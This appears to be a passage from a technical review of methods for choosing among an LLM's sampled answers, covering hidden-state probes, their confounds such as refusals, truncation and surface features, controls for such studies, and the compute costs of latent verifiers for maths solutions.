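At a temperature of 0.5, the model mostly repeats its most likely wrong answer. At 2, the thirty unlikely answers take probability from both that answer and the right one, so coverage falls slightly and the number of competing wrong answers nearly doubles. A high temperature would raise the right answer's probability if it were one of the unlikely ones, so the best setting depends on the question.

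There is little evidence from real models. Orgad and colleagues chose temperature 1 because lower temperatures "generally produced less truthful answers across repeated trials", but they give no figures. A random sample is usually more accurate at lower temperatures, so they may mean that fewer pools contained a correct answer.

The accuracy of choosing a candidate at random also indicates the quality of a pool. In the thousand-sample experiment, it averaged 13.3%, which is 30% of coverage. So in a pool with at least one correct answer, about 30% of the candidates were correct on average, and for Gemma about 23%. The paper doesn't specify whether the random choice counted duplicates, so these percentages could describe all the samples or only the distinct answers. If it ignored duplicates, a typical sample could be much more accurate than 13.3%, and the low figure would mean that the pools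 held many different wrong names.

### Unchosen tokens, other prompts and reasoning

Sampling is an inefficient way to find unlikely answers because it keeps returning the likely ones. Alternatively, the model can complete an answer from each of the few most probable first tokens. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (ICLR 2026) suggests that one of these answers is often right. Its measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which at least one of the $k$ most probable tokens matches the reference answer. For Llama 3 8B on facts drawn from Wikipedia, the paper's text reports 17.2% for one token and 57.9% for five. An appendix table gives lower figures for five tokens, from 48.3% for the most popular subjects to 36.9% for the least popular.

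Hits@k is a generous measure of coverage, because a token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the reference answer, so "the" would match "Netherlands". With 100 tokens, Llama 3 8B scores 90.5% on the most popular subjects and 87.1% on the least popular, while its accuracy with greedy decoding falls from 9.8% to 5.1%. The paper interprets the small drop in Hits@k as a sign that models store obscure facts they fail to output. Chance matches would produce the same pattern, because they depend little on popularity.

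The paper's other experiment is more convincing because the model has to finish the answer. The prompt allowed the reply "unsure", so the researchers removed that and other uninformative tokens, took the most probable token left, and let the model continue from it. On the most popular subjects, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama 3 8B, from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama 3 70B, and from 16.5% to 16.7% for Mistral 7B. These gains are far smaller than one would expect from Hits@k, although following five tokens instead of one would find more correct answers. Neither experiment used a probe, but a probe might do well with a pool of answers continued from five different first tokens, because those answers usually differ from each other.

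Asking in several ways might also widen the pool. Gekhman and colleagues drew all thousand samples with a single prompt, which they hadn't tried to optimise. If one prompt gives the right answer with probability $p_A$ and another with probability $p_B$, splitting $N$ samples evenly between them gives a coverage of

$$1-(1-p_A)^{N/2}(1-p_B)^{N/2}$$

Suppose each sample from prompt A is correct with probability $p_A$, and each sample from prompt B with probability $p_B$. If $p_A = 0$ and $p_B = 0.1$, splitting 30 samples evenly between the prompts, rather than drawing them all from A, raises the chance of at least one correct answer from zero to 79%. If both probabilities are 0.05, splitting changes nothing. Iyengar proves that mixing in samples from a second model helps only if that model does better on the questions the first still fails, and the same should hold for two prompts. Llama 3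 8B and Gemma 7B tended to fail on the same maths problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates, and two prompts for one model may well be even more alike.

Adding the words "think step-by-step" to factual questions slightly improved recall in all four models tested in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gained 1.1% on TriviaQA and 1.3% on a set of search queries. However, the experiment compared one prompt with another, and a mixture of prompts could increase coverage even if neither is better on average.

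Letting the model reason before it answers has a much larger effect. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, drawing up to 100 answers per question. Half of the 2,000 questions came from the same four templates as the thousand-sample experiment, and the rest came from a checked version of SimpleQA. Reasoning raised coverage for every model on both sets and nearly doubled it in some cases, including Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA. The benefit was often greater with many samples than with one.

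Part of the benefit comes from more computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, single-answer accuracy was 26.2% on SimpleQA, compared with 20.6% without reasoning, and 55.4% on the template questions, compared with 45.7%. Writing the phrase once helped less, so the length matters, though on SimpleQA the benefit shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens.

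The rest seems to come from recalling related facts. The researchers listed the facts in each piece of reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the list to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain in coverage. The model may recall different facts in different samples, so reasoning could also make the candidates more varied.

The higher coverage helps only if the selector can pick out the extra correct answers. With Qwen3-14B, which also reasoned before answering, the probe picked a correct answer for only 30% of the SimpleQA questions that had a correct sample.

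## What besides factual knowledge can raise the score

When a probe picks out a correct answer that greedy decoding and the vote both missed, it is tempting to conclude that the model knew the answer all along. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The probe picks correct answers more often than rules based on the model's outputs do.
2. The probe reads nothing except the model's hidden states.
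3. So the hidden states encode which answer is correct, and the model knows more than it states.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* uses selection this way, as a diagnostic rather than a proposed fix for errors. Orgad and colleagues reason that if the probe's choices were about as accurate as greedy decoding, the model's outputs would match what it encodes as correct, while a difference in either direction would mean that they don't match. They suggest that this mismatch could happen because models are trained to produce likely text, which isn't always true.

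Premise 2 is true, but a hidden state reflects everything the model has processed up to that token, including the answer's length, its wording and whether it is a refusal. The probe also has weights fitted to thousands of labelled answers. So the conclusion follows only if right and wrong answers to the same question differ in no other way that the probe could have learned to use.

### Where the probe beats the outputs

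Premise 1 doesn't hold for every model. The next table compares the probe with the best output-based score in Orgad and colleagues' error-detection tests on trivia. For all four models, that score is the lowest token probability or logit in the exact answer. The last column gives the probe's lead over the vote when choosing among 30 samples.

| Model | Best output score, AUROC | Probe, AUROC | Probe minus vote, points |
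|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.85 | 0.84 | −3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.79 | 0.83 | +2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.85 | +4 |

The probe beat the vote only for the two models where it also beat the output scores at spotting errors. This pattern is only suggestive, because four models would fall into the same order on both comparisons by chance 1 time in 24, and a badly trained probe would do worse on both.

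The probe's AUROC is nearly the same in all four rows. The gap is wider for the Instruct models because their output scores are worse. Instruction training may have made the token probabilities less informative while leaving the hidden states mostly unchanged. If so, the "hidden" knowledge would be information that was still present in the base model's outputs. However, the base and Instruct models generated different answers to different prompts, so comparing the rows doesn't isolate the effect of instruction training.

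### Refusals and unfinished answers

A model that replies "I can't answer that" gets no credit on a trivia test. If most of its samples are refusals, the vote returns a refusal, and a selector can raise the score just by returning any other answer. On questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct mostly refused, the probe was right 28% of the time. The vote was never right on these questions, which is almost guaranteed because at least half the samples for each are refusals.

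Random choice is a better baseline than the vote. The table gives accuracy on the mostly refused questions and on the mostly wrong questions with at least one correct sample. The vote scored 0.00 in both groups for every model.

| Model | Refused: random | Refused: probe | Mostly wrong: random | Mostly wrong: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
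| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Discarding the refusals and picking at random from the remaining answers would score at least twice as well as random choice on the refused questions, because it would remove at least half of each pool and no correct answers. For Llama 3 8B, that gives at least 0.14, nearly the probe's 0.16. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, it gives at least 0.12, and would match the probe's 0.28 if refusals made up about 79% of the samples. Filtering out refusals might therefore explain most of the probe's success on these questions, or less than half of it.

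The probe may not have had to learn to avoid refusals. Orgad and colleagues left refusals out of its training data, and the probe reads the last token of the exact answer, which a refusal doesn't have. If the selector skipped samples with no exact answer while the vote counted them, the probe had an advantage unrelated to hidden states.

How much this adds to the overall result depends on how often the model refuses. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe leads the vote by 4 points. If 7% of the questions were mostly refused, getting 28% of them right would add 2 points, half of the lead. Refusals can't explain the probe's score on the mostly wrong questions, where it gets 0.53, far above the 0.15 for random choice.

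It's also debatable whether replacing a refusal with a guess is an improvement. Plain accuracy scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer. If a right answer scored +1, a wrong answer −1 and a refusal zero, the probe's choices on the mostly refused questions could average as low as 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44, compared with zero for always refusing.

Unfinished answers cause a similar problem. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin found that labels on a set of grade-school maths problems partly reflected the length limit. With at most 224 new tokens, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct. With 448, 94.2% of the answers that stated a readable result were correct. Many of the answers marked wrong under the shorter limit had been cut off, so a probe trained on those labels could do well by detecting unfinished solutions.

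### A selector that never sees the hidden states

The same study tested whether surface features could replace the probe. It used Ouro-RLTT, a "looped" model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. In each synthetic logic puzzle, the model had to judge from given facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The model answered each puzzle four times, and a linear probe on the hidden states of the complete answers chose one answer.

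Of the held-out puzzles, 39 had both right and wrong sampled answers. The probe chose correctly on 34 of them, compared with 23 expected from random choice. But another selector chose correctly on 35 using only the answer's length, a length ratio, whether there was a final-answer line and whether the answer had hit the token limit. For 34 of the 39 puzzles, at least one answer had no readable result. Avoiding such answers was enough to guarantee a correct choice on 26 puzzles, more than the 23 expected from random choice on all 39.

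Kirin then resampled until every puzzle had four readable answers, without looking at which were correct. This left 32 groups with both right and wrong answers:

| Selector | Mixed pool, 39 groups | Readable answers only, 32 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice (expected) | 23.0 | 20.7 |
| Surface features | 35 | 24 |
| Probe | 34 | 27 |

The probe still beat random choice. Its lead over the surface features was 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6 to 25, so the hidden states may have added a lot or nothing. If the true lead is 9 points, distinguishing it from zero would take roughly three times as many mixed groups.

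This small, single-author study tested one unusual model family on puzzles that require no factual recall. The result may not carry over to trivia, where an answer that is just a name offers fewer surface clues than a worked solution. The study does show that beating random choice by a wide margin (the odds of doing so by luck were about 1 in 40,000 in the first pool) is little evidence of where the gain comes from.

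### How good does the text-only reader have to be?

An answer's text contains subtler clues than its length and format, so a stronger control is to train a classifier on the words themselves and check whether the probe outperforms it.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe on Gemma 3 27B with a text-only control. The model answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged each of its answers, and then answered again. The probe, on the newline just after the first answer, predicted whether the model would accept that answer, whether it would change it, and whether the second answer would be correct. The control used 202 features: 100 word features from the question, 100 from the answer, and the length of each.

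The text-only control did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.564 for accepting the answer, 0.564 for changing it and 0.585 for the second answer being correct. The probe reached 0.986 for accepting the answer, so surface text can hardly explain that result. Predicting whether the second answer was correct is the target closest to knowing the right answer. The probe reached only 0.614 on it, in cases where the model had changed a wrong first answer, which is a slim lead over the control if both figures cover the same answers. None of the three targets is a choice among samples, so the study doesn't show how well a text-only selector would rerank them.

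A hundred word features are also a weak reader for trivia, where most answers are names that seldom repeat. The strength of the reader matters a great deal, as another of Kirin's experiments shows. The task was to predict, from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, whether the eventual answer to a logic puzzle would be correct:

| Reader | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.641 |
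| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 0.552 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned | 0.770 |

The hidden-state probe had no advantage over DeBERTa, a language model built for reading text. If the study had used only one of the two weaker readers as a control, it would have seemed that hidden states hold information that the text doesn't. But DeBERTa wasn't a stable control, because its score fell to 0.523 after a small change in how the labels treated answers that contradict themselves.

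Comparing answers to the same question doesn't fully solve the problem either. On a second set of puzzles, the probe scored the correct answer above the wrong one in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, which question difficulty can't explain. But the word-frequency classifier did so in 75%. In a later check of all 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion first in 78% of them. The probe was right on 76% of those pairs and 52% of the others, so it seems to have mostly detected answers that were about to state their conclusion early.

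A text-only reader can also be a poor control for factual questions if it uses facts learned in training. For example, a large language model given "Frederick Forsyth" as the answer to a question about *The Kill List* may have learned who wrote the book. If it matched the probe, that wouldn't show that the probe relies on surface clues. The ideal control would detect style and format well but have no factual knowledge. The nearest practical option may be a small model trained from scratch on the labelled answers.

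Plausibility is harder to classify. If a question asks for someone's spouse and a candidate answer is the name of a city, rejecting it takes no knowledge of the marriage. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma judge wrong answers written by another model. Its sensitivity, measured as d′ (where zero means no ability to tell right from wrong answers), was 5.08 for answers from an unrelated subject and 2.57 for plausible ones, compared with 1.67 for Gemma's own errors. Any scorer will therefore tend to look better when tested on invented wrong answers than on the model's own mistakes.

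### What the probe can learn from its labels

A linear probe trained on 2,000 questions can learn which answers tend to be correct, even though it can't store who wrote an obscure novel that those questions don't mention.

Suppose a model often proposes both Ford and Bugatti when asked who made a car. In the training set, "Ford" was correct half the time it was proposed, and "Bugatti" was correct a tenth of the time. A probe that scored each name by its past success rate would always prefer Ford. If the same rates held in the test, and the two names were correct independently of each other, the probe would choose correctly 90% of the time when exactly one of them was right, without using the question. The model's hidden states would only need to show which name was proposed, because the probe would learn the success rates from the training labels.

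Gekhman and colleagues address part of this in their definition of knowledge, which assumes that nobody fitted the scorer's parameters on the fact under test. How far a study guards against such shortcuts depends on what it keeps apart in training and testing:

| Kept apart | Shortcut this blocks | Shortcut that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the same question | Remembering which answer was correct | Learning the fact from a related question |
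| Related facts | Working out a test answer from a training fact | Favouring names that are often correct |
| Candidate names | Favouring particular names | Patterns in one kind of question |
| Kinds of question | Patterns in one kind of question | Patterns found everywhere, such as length |

Gekhman and colleagues kept the training and test sets from sharing questions or related facts, but the same record label could still be the right answer in both, and both sets used the same four kinds of question. A probe could therefore score better by learning which names tend to be correct. Their knowledge-aware training doesn't remove this shortcut, since the correct examples could still favour certain names.

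Even the first separation is easy to get wrong. Kirin reports that an earlier paper on the same model built several rows from each source item and then split the rows at random, so rows from the same item ended up in both the training and test sets. The researcher also always placed the better of two candidates first in the test, and the scorer turned out to favour whichever came first. Both errors inflated the published results.

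Labels can also teach a probe to correct a model's habits. Orgad and colleagues repeated their selection test on arithmetic problems and on Winobias, a set of sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The model has to decide which of the two people the pronoun refers to. The table gives the probe's lead over the vote in percentage points:

| Model | Trivia | Arithmetic | Winobias |
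|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −3 | +11 | +21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | +8 | +18 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +4 | +13 | +2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | +2 | 0 | +7 |

The probe's average lead was under a point on trivia, 8 points on arithmetic and 12 on Winobias. Winobias requires no factual recall because the sentence contains everything the model needs. Models tend to follow gender stereotypes on this task. A probe trained on about 1,500 labelled sentences of the same form could learn when the stereotype is likely to be wrong, which would improve its choices whether or not the model represents its own answer as wrong. Alternatively, the model might resolve the pronoun correctly in its hidden states but still write the stereotyped answer. The selection result fits both explanations.

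### Moving the probe to new questions

A probe should work on questions unlike those it was trained on if it detects whether the model believes an answer, but not if it has learned patterns specific to one dataset. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine.

Most of the transferred probes beat chance, but that alone doesn't show a general signal of truth. The smallest logit in the exact answer also beats chance, and it needs no training. Transferred probes rarely had a higher AUROC than this score, and the exceptions were mostly between similar tasks. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set about which actor played which film role) and among three sets of common-sense problems. The researchers conclude that models have several separate, skill-specific signals of correctness.

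Two features of the test favoured transfer. For each dataset, the researchers used the layer and token that worked best on that dataset, which a user facing new questions wouldn't know. They also counted an AUROC of 0.35 as 0.65, since a reliably reversed signal still carries information. A selector has no way to detect the reversal, so it would keep choosing the worse answers.

Probes also have only a small lead on factual questions. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe trained and tested on the same factual dataset scored only 0.07 to 0.10 higher than the smallest logit, so even a modest drop on new questions would eliminate its lead. This is consistent with *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, where a probe trained on trivia had no overall advantage over the vote on other factual questions.

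Newer work finds large drops too. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, trained linear probes on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using one reading or reasoning benchmark at a time, and tested them on the others. These are the average accuracies for three of the eight training sets and for all eight:

| Training set | Linear probe, same benchmark | Linear probe, other benchmarks | Trajectory method, other benchmarks |
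|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 84.0% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Everyday events (HellaSwag) | 88.6% | 62.6% | 68.9% |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 83.7% | 50.6% | 53.0% |
| Average of all eight | 81.0% | 64.6% | 70.3% |

They attribute the drops to probes picking up the wording of a particular dataset. Their own method uses the change in the hidden state from each layer to the next, on the theory that this subtraction removes much of the fixed information about which words are present. A small neural network takes these changes across every layer and token as input. It transferred better on average, but still transferred poorly when trained on yes/no questions.

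The benchmarks differ in prompt format as well as subject, so the drops mix both effects. The probes also judged answer options that came with the benchmarks, and choosing among a model's own samples may be harder. Kirin tested this with probes trained to rank candidates from public datasets, many with deliberately corrupted wrong answers. On the model's own samples, their AUROC was between 0.35 and 0.48, no better than guessing, though the test had only 16 questions.

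Some probe signals may transfer between tasks better than others. Kumaran and colleagues tested probes across trivia and a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Probes for whether the model would accept its own answer transferred, but probes for whether it could correct an error relied on almost unrelated directions in the two tasks. The signal of doubt about an answer may therefore be more general than the information about what the right answer is. That may suit reranking, because a selector mostly needs to compare the candidates it has.

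Rewording the question would be a less demanding test than changing the subject. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording per question, so a probe that worked only after "Who is the author of" would not be penalized. Scoring the same candidates under several wordings would show whether the ranking depends on the wording, without requiring new samples or labels.

### Readable but not used

Even a probe that passed all these tests would show only that someone can tell from the hidden states whether an answer is correct. Saying that the model knows the answer may also imply that the model itself can use that information.

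Kumaran and colleagues tested this with a prompt that asked Gemma to check an answer. They replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which cut d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and then restored the original hidden state at one position and layer at a time. Restoring the newline after the answer recovered about 74% of the lost ability. Restoring either of two later positions recovered none of it, although a probe could predict the model's verdict from those positions too. A probe can therefore read information at a position where that information has no effect on what the model does.

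Kirin added directions derived from probes and related methods to the hidden states to try to make the model answer better. None of the seven ways of choosing the direction gave a consistent improvement. The tests were small, and a different direction or strength might have worked.

Gekhman and colleagues' definition of knowledge depends only on how answers are ranked, so it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information. This makes the claim testable, but weaker than what most people would take "the model knows" to mean.

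### Controls for a selection study

A study that wants to draw conclusions about knowledge from better selection would need at least these controls:

- **The same pool for every selector.** Remove refusals, truncated answers and unreadable ones before comparing the probe with the vote, and report separately how much the removal itself helps.
- **Selectors trained on text alone.** Give them the same labels as the probe, and try more than one, since a weak reader proves little.
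- **Trained output scores.** Use the same labels to tune scores based on token probabilities and on the margin between "true" and "false".
- **Swapped questions.** Score each candidate after a different question of the same kind. A probe that still picks the right answers is relying on the names.
- **New names and new kinds of question.** Test on candidates and relations that were absent from training.
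- **Shuffled labels.** Retrain the probe on scrambled labels to check that it falls to chance. In one of Kirin's ranking tests, such probes picked the best candidate 33% to 42% of the time, when chance was 28%, and the cause is still unknown.

The study also needs enough questions with both right and wrong samples to tell two selectors apart.

A probe can be useful without proving anything about knowledge. If it raises accuracy by avoiding refusals and half-finished answers, users still get more correct answers, and Orgad and colleagues recommend probes for specific tasks despite their poor transfer. But the source of the gain matters in practice because it determines whether a simpler method would work as well and whether the gain will last. On the logic puzzles, four surface features could replace the probe. Raising the token limit there would probably leave fewer unfinished answers to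 avoid, which could remove much of the probe's advantage over random choice.

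## What selection costs, and verifiers built to make it cheap

Scoring an answer with a linear probe takes almost no computation. Most of the resources reranking needs go to generating the answers, labeling the training data, and running the model somewhere its hidden states can be read.

### Thirty short answers from an 8-billion-parameter model

For each token it processes, a language model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token. Suppose it reads a 50-token question and samples thirty answers of ten tokens each:

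| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Read the question once | 50 × 16 billion | 0.8 trillion |
| Generate one greedy answer | 10 × 16 billion | 0.16 trillion |
| Sample thirty answers | 30 × 10 × 16 billion | 4.8 trillion |
| Score one answer with a linear probe | 2 × 4,096 | about 8,000 |
| Score thirty answers with P(True) | 30 × 80 × 16 billion | 38 trillion |

The last row assumes the checking prompt adds 80 tokens per candidate. Sampling the thirty answers takes about 20 million times as many operations as scoring them with the probe.

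These figures leave out attention over earlier tokens, which adds little computation for texts this short. They also assume that the model processes the question once and reuses the cached result for every sample. Without the cache, processing the question thirty times would take 24 trillion operations instead of 0.8 trillion. With it, reranking takes about six times as many operations as greedy decoding (5.6 trillion against 0.96 trillion). The ratio would be closer to thirty if the answers were long.

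Most of the computation listed for P(True) in the table is avoidable. If the thirty samples contain only six different names, the model needs to check only six, which reduces 38 trillion operations to 7.7 trillion. If 60 of the 80 tokens are the same for every candidate and come before the answer, the model can also process them once and cache the result. It then processes 60 + 6 × 20 = 180 tokens, which takes 2.9 trillion operations, fewer than the sampling. Saving compute is therefore a weak reason on its own to prefer a probe to P(True) for short answers.

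The number of operations is also a rough guide to waiting time. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), which uses probes to decide when a model needs a tool, gives typical times of 10 to 100 milliseconds to read a prompt and 5 to 50 milliseconds to generate each token. A model can read all of a prompt's tokens at once but has to write its answer one token at a time, so an 80-token checking prompt may take less time to read than a ten-token answer takes to write. Generating thirty samples in parallel may also take little longer than generating one if the hardware has spare capacity. A busy server has none, so the operation count matters more there.

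### Saving the hidden states or running the model again

The 8,000 operations for the probe don't include computing the hidden state, which the model already does while generating the answer. The system only has to copy the state before discarding it. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, copying one token's hidden states from every layer and applying a linear probe took 0.35 milliseconds for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.69 milliseconds for a 70-billion-parameter model. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that larger probes took at most 5.62 milliseconds per answer in batches, while generating an answer took 4.33 seconds.

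Storage depends on how many hidden states the probe uses. One hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. The same study saved hidden states from 32 layers for 96 tokens, which took 24 megabytes per answer. Saving all 32 layers for every token of a 5,000-token solution would take about 1.25 gigabytes.

Hidden states can be harder to obtain than the amount of computation suggests, because software built for fast generation may not return them. *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski et al., 2025) warns that extracting them may slow generation significantly in practice. To reduce this overhead, *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva et al., 2025) builds the extraction into a pipeline based on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models.

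The alternative is a second pass, in which the model rereads the question and the finished answer, as in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. With the question cached, this takes another 4.8 trillion operations in the example, or about 1 trillion if there are only six different answers. The second pass can take much less time than the original sampling because the model reads each answer all at once.

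### Labels, and what else the same computation could buy

Labelling happens only once, but it can take a lot of compute. Gekhman and colleagues' knowledge-aware recipe has a 14-billion-parameter judge grade 200 samples for each of 2,000 training questions. If each judgement took 300 tokens, grading all 400,000 samples would use as many operations as answering 600,000 questions with thirty samples each. Most of this grading is avoidable because the recipe needs only one randomly chosen wrong answer per question. Grading the samples in random order and stopping at the first wrong one gives the same result.

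Other training sets have been cheap. Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues labelled the reasoning steps in about 32,000 maths solutions for $200 and trained their probe in four GPU-hours. They used a language model to label the steps and gave it the reference answers. Labels from the 8-billion-parameter model that had written the solutions worked slightly better overall than labels from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. But each new model needs its own probe, so anyone who changes models often will have to repeat the work.

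Once the probe is trained, almost all the extra compute that reranking requires over greedy decoding goes to sampling. A majority vote also requires sampling, so the fair comparison between the two is accuracy with the same number of samples. By that measure, the probe's accuracy on trivia and similar questions ranged from about 3 points below the vote's to 5 points above it.

The 5.6 trillion operations in the example would also be enough for a larger model, with 47 billion parameters, to read the question and give one greedy answer. That model needs about six times as much memory, but it may be the better use of the computation for someone who has the memory.

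### Verifiers for long solutions

Research on the compute needed for verification has focused on maths, where a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model uses about 80 trillion operations to write a 5,000-token solution. The usual verifier is a reward model, a separate language model trained to score solutions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters uses about 70 trillion more operations to read that solution. Several teams have tried to avoid this extra step by scoring the hidden states that the first model produces as it writes.

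Piotrowski and colleagues call their verifier LiLaVe. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduce SWIFT in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*. *TrajSelector* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *HSRM* use only the hidden states at the ends of reasoning steps. *Tracing the Traces* (Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues, 2025) measures how the hidden states change during reasoning, using formulas that need no training.

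| Method | Hidden states used | How it scores a solution | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiLaVe | Last 16 tokens, five layers | Decision trees score each state, then an average | Not a neural network |
| SWIFT | Every token, every layer | Weighted average of linear scores | 0.2 to 0.3 million |
| TrajSelector | End of each step, last layer | A small language model rates each step, then an average | 0.6 billion |
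| HSRM | End of each step, last layer | A two-layer transformer gives one score | 2 to 3.4 million |
| Latent-trajectory signals | Averages over 500-token segments, all layers | Size and direction of the changes | None |

SWIFT is the closest to an ordinary linear probe. It joins the hidden states from all the layers at token $t$ into one vector $h_t$ and computes two numbers from it, a reward $r_t = w_r \cdot h_t + b_r$ and a gate $g_t = \sigma(w_g \cdot h_t + b_g)$. The solution's score is

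$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

The gate determines how much each token counts. If two tokens have rewards of 2 and −1 and gates of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 1.7. A system could update the two sums during generation, so it wouldn't need to store the hidden states.

TrajSelector has to score individual steps, but its training labels cover only the final answer. Each step in a correct solution gets the label "right", even though some of those steps may be mistaken. To allow for this, the verifier can also call a step neutral. For a correct solution with $T$ steps, the loss is

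$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\big(p_t^{\text{right}} + p_t^{\text{neutral}}\big)$$

and for an incorrect one, "wrong" replaces "right". A verifier that called every step neutral would have a loss of zero while learning nothing, so the formula alone doesn't explain why training works. In practice the neutral option improved selection over an ordinary two-class loss.

The latent-trajectory signals start from the average hidden state in each 500-token segment. If $\bar h_n$ is the average for segment $n$ of $N$ at one layer, then

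$$\text{net change} = \frac{\lVert \bar h_N - \bar h_1 \rVert}{N}, \qquad \text{cumulative change} = \sum_{n=2}^{N}\lVert \bar h_n - \bar h_{n-1}\rVert$$

A third signal, aligned change, is the average cosine similarity between each step $\bar h_n - \bar h_{n-1}$ and the overall change $\bar h_N - \bar h_1$. All three signals are averaged over layers. Correct solutions tended to have a higher net change, a lower cumulative change and steps that pointed more consistently in the overall direction. Net change is divided by the number of segments and cumulative change is summed over them, so both tend to favour shorter solutions.

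### Accuracy against a vote and against reward models

TrajSelector has the clearest advantage over a majority vote. The next table gives average accuracy on six sets of competition maths problems, with solutions from Qwen3-8B. The reward-model column shows the best of seven reward models at each pool size.

| Samples | Majority vote | Best reward model | TrajSelector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 52.0 |
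| 10 | 46.1 | 49.1 | 53.3 |
| 16 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 55.8 |
| 32 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 58.8 |

TrajSelector's 4.6-point lead over the vote at 32 samples comes from 13 problems out of 260. That lead would be statistically significant if one selector was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 40 problems. The test is noisy, since the vote did worse with ten samples than with five, but TrajSelector was ahead at all four pool sizes.

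LiLaVe worked less well for picking a single solution. With up to 16 samples from Llama 3.1 8B, returning the highest-scoring solution became less accurate than an unweighted vote as the number of samples grew. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that larger pools were more likely to contain a wrong solution with a high score. A vote weighted by LiLaVe's scores did best on all four maths datasets, though on two of them its lead was small and shrank with more samples. Taubenfeld and colleagues found the same pattern with P(True).

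SWIFT and HSRM are harder to judge because their main comparisons are with reward models, not with a vote. SWIFT averaged 57.5% on competition maths, while the best of six existing reward models reached 52.9%. But some of those reward models were weak baselines. On multiple-choice algebra problems, Ministral-8B was right 56.6% of the time with one sample. Choosing among 64 samples with the reward model Eurus-7B lowered accuracy to 27.2%, while choosing with SWIFT raised it to 78.0%.

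Eurus-7B had also not been trained on solutions from these models. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned it on SWIFT's training data, SWIFT's average lead fell from 26.3 points to 4.9 on the algebra problems and from 4.2 to 0.6 on grade-school maths. On competition maths, the lead stayed above 6 points. So part of SWIFT's advantage came from its training data, and part probably came from using hidden states.

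*HSRM* reports that its verifier matched or beat a text-only verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. It nearly matched a 7-billion-parameter reward model on grade-school maths but trailed it on harder problems. The paper also compares HSRM with scores that need almost no extra computation, such as a solution's total log-probability or length. HSRM beat the best of these in 12 settings, tied in two and lost in two, with an average lead of 0.6 points. This comparison favours the simple scores because it uses the best one for each setting, chosen after the results were known, but a simple score still often gives most of the benefit.

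The two studies differ on which training loss works best. Using the same verifier and data, *HSRM* got 85.9% on grade-school maths with a pairwise loss and 83.9% with a logistic loss on single solutions. On competition maths the difference was within the noise. Guo and colleagues found that the single-solution loss worked best on average for SWIFT, though a pairwise loss sometimes beat it.

### How much computation these verifiers save

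LiLaVe scored 1,319 solutions in about 3.4 seconds on a laptop's processor once the hidden states had been extracted. A verifier based on an 8-billion-parameter language model took nearly 20 minutes on a large GPU, which makes LiLaVe about 350 times faster. But when the generator and the language-model verifier are about the same size, generating the solutions takes about as much computation as verifying them, so the total saving is at most a factor of two, as Piotrowski and colleagues point out.

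In the example of a 5,000-token solution, generation takes 80 trillion operations and a 7-billion-parameter reward model takes 70 trillion. If the solution has 100 steps, TrajSelector's small language model processes 100 hidden states, which takes about 0.12 trillion operations. Replacing the reward model with TrajSelector therefore cuts the total from 150 trillion to just over 80 trillion, but it saves no computation compared with a majority vote.

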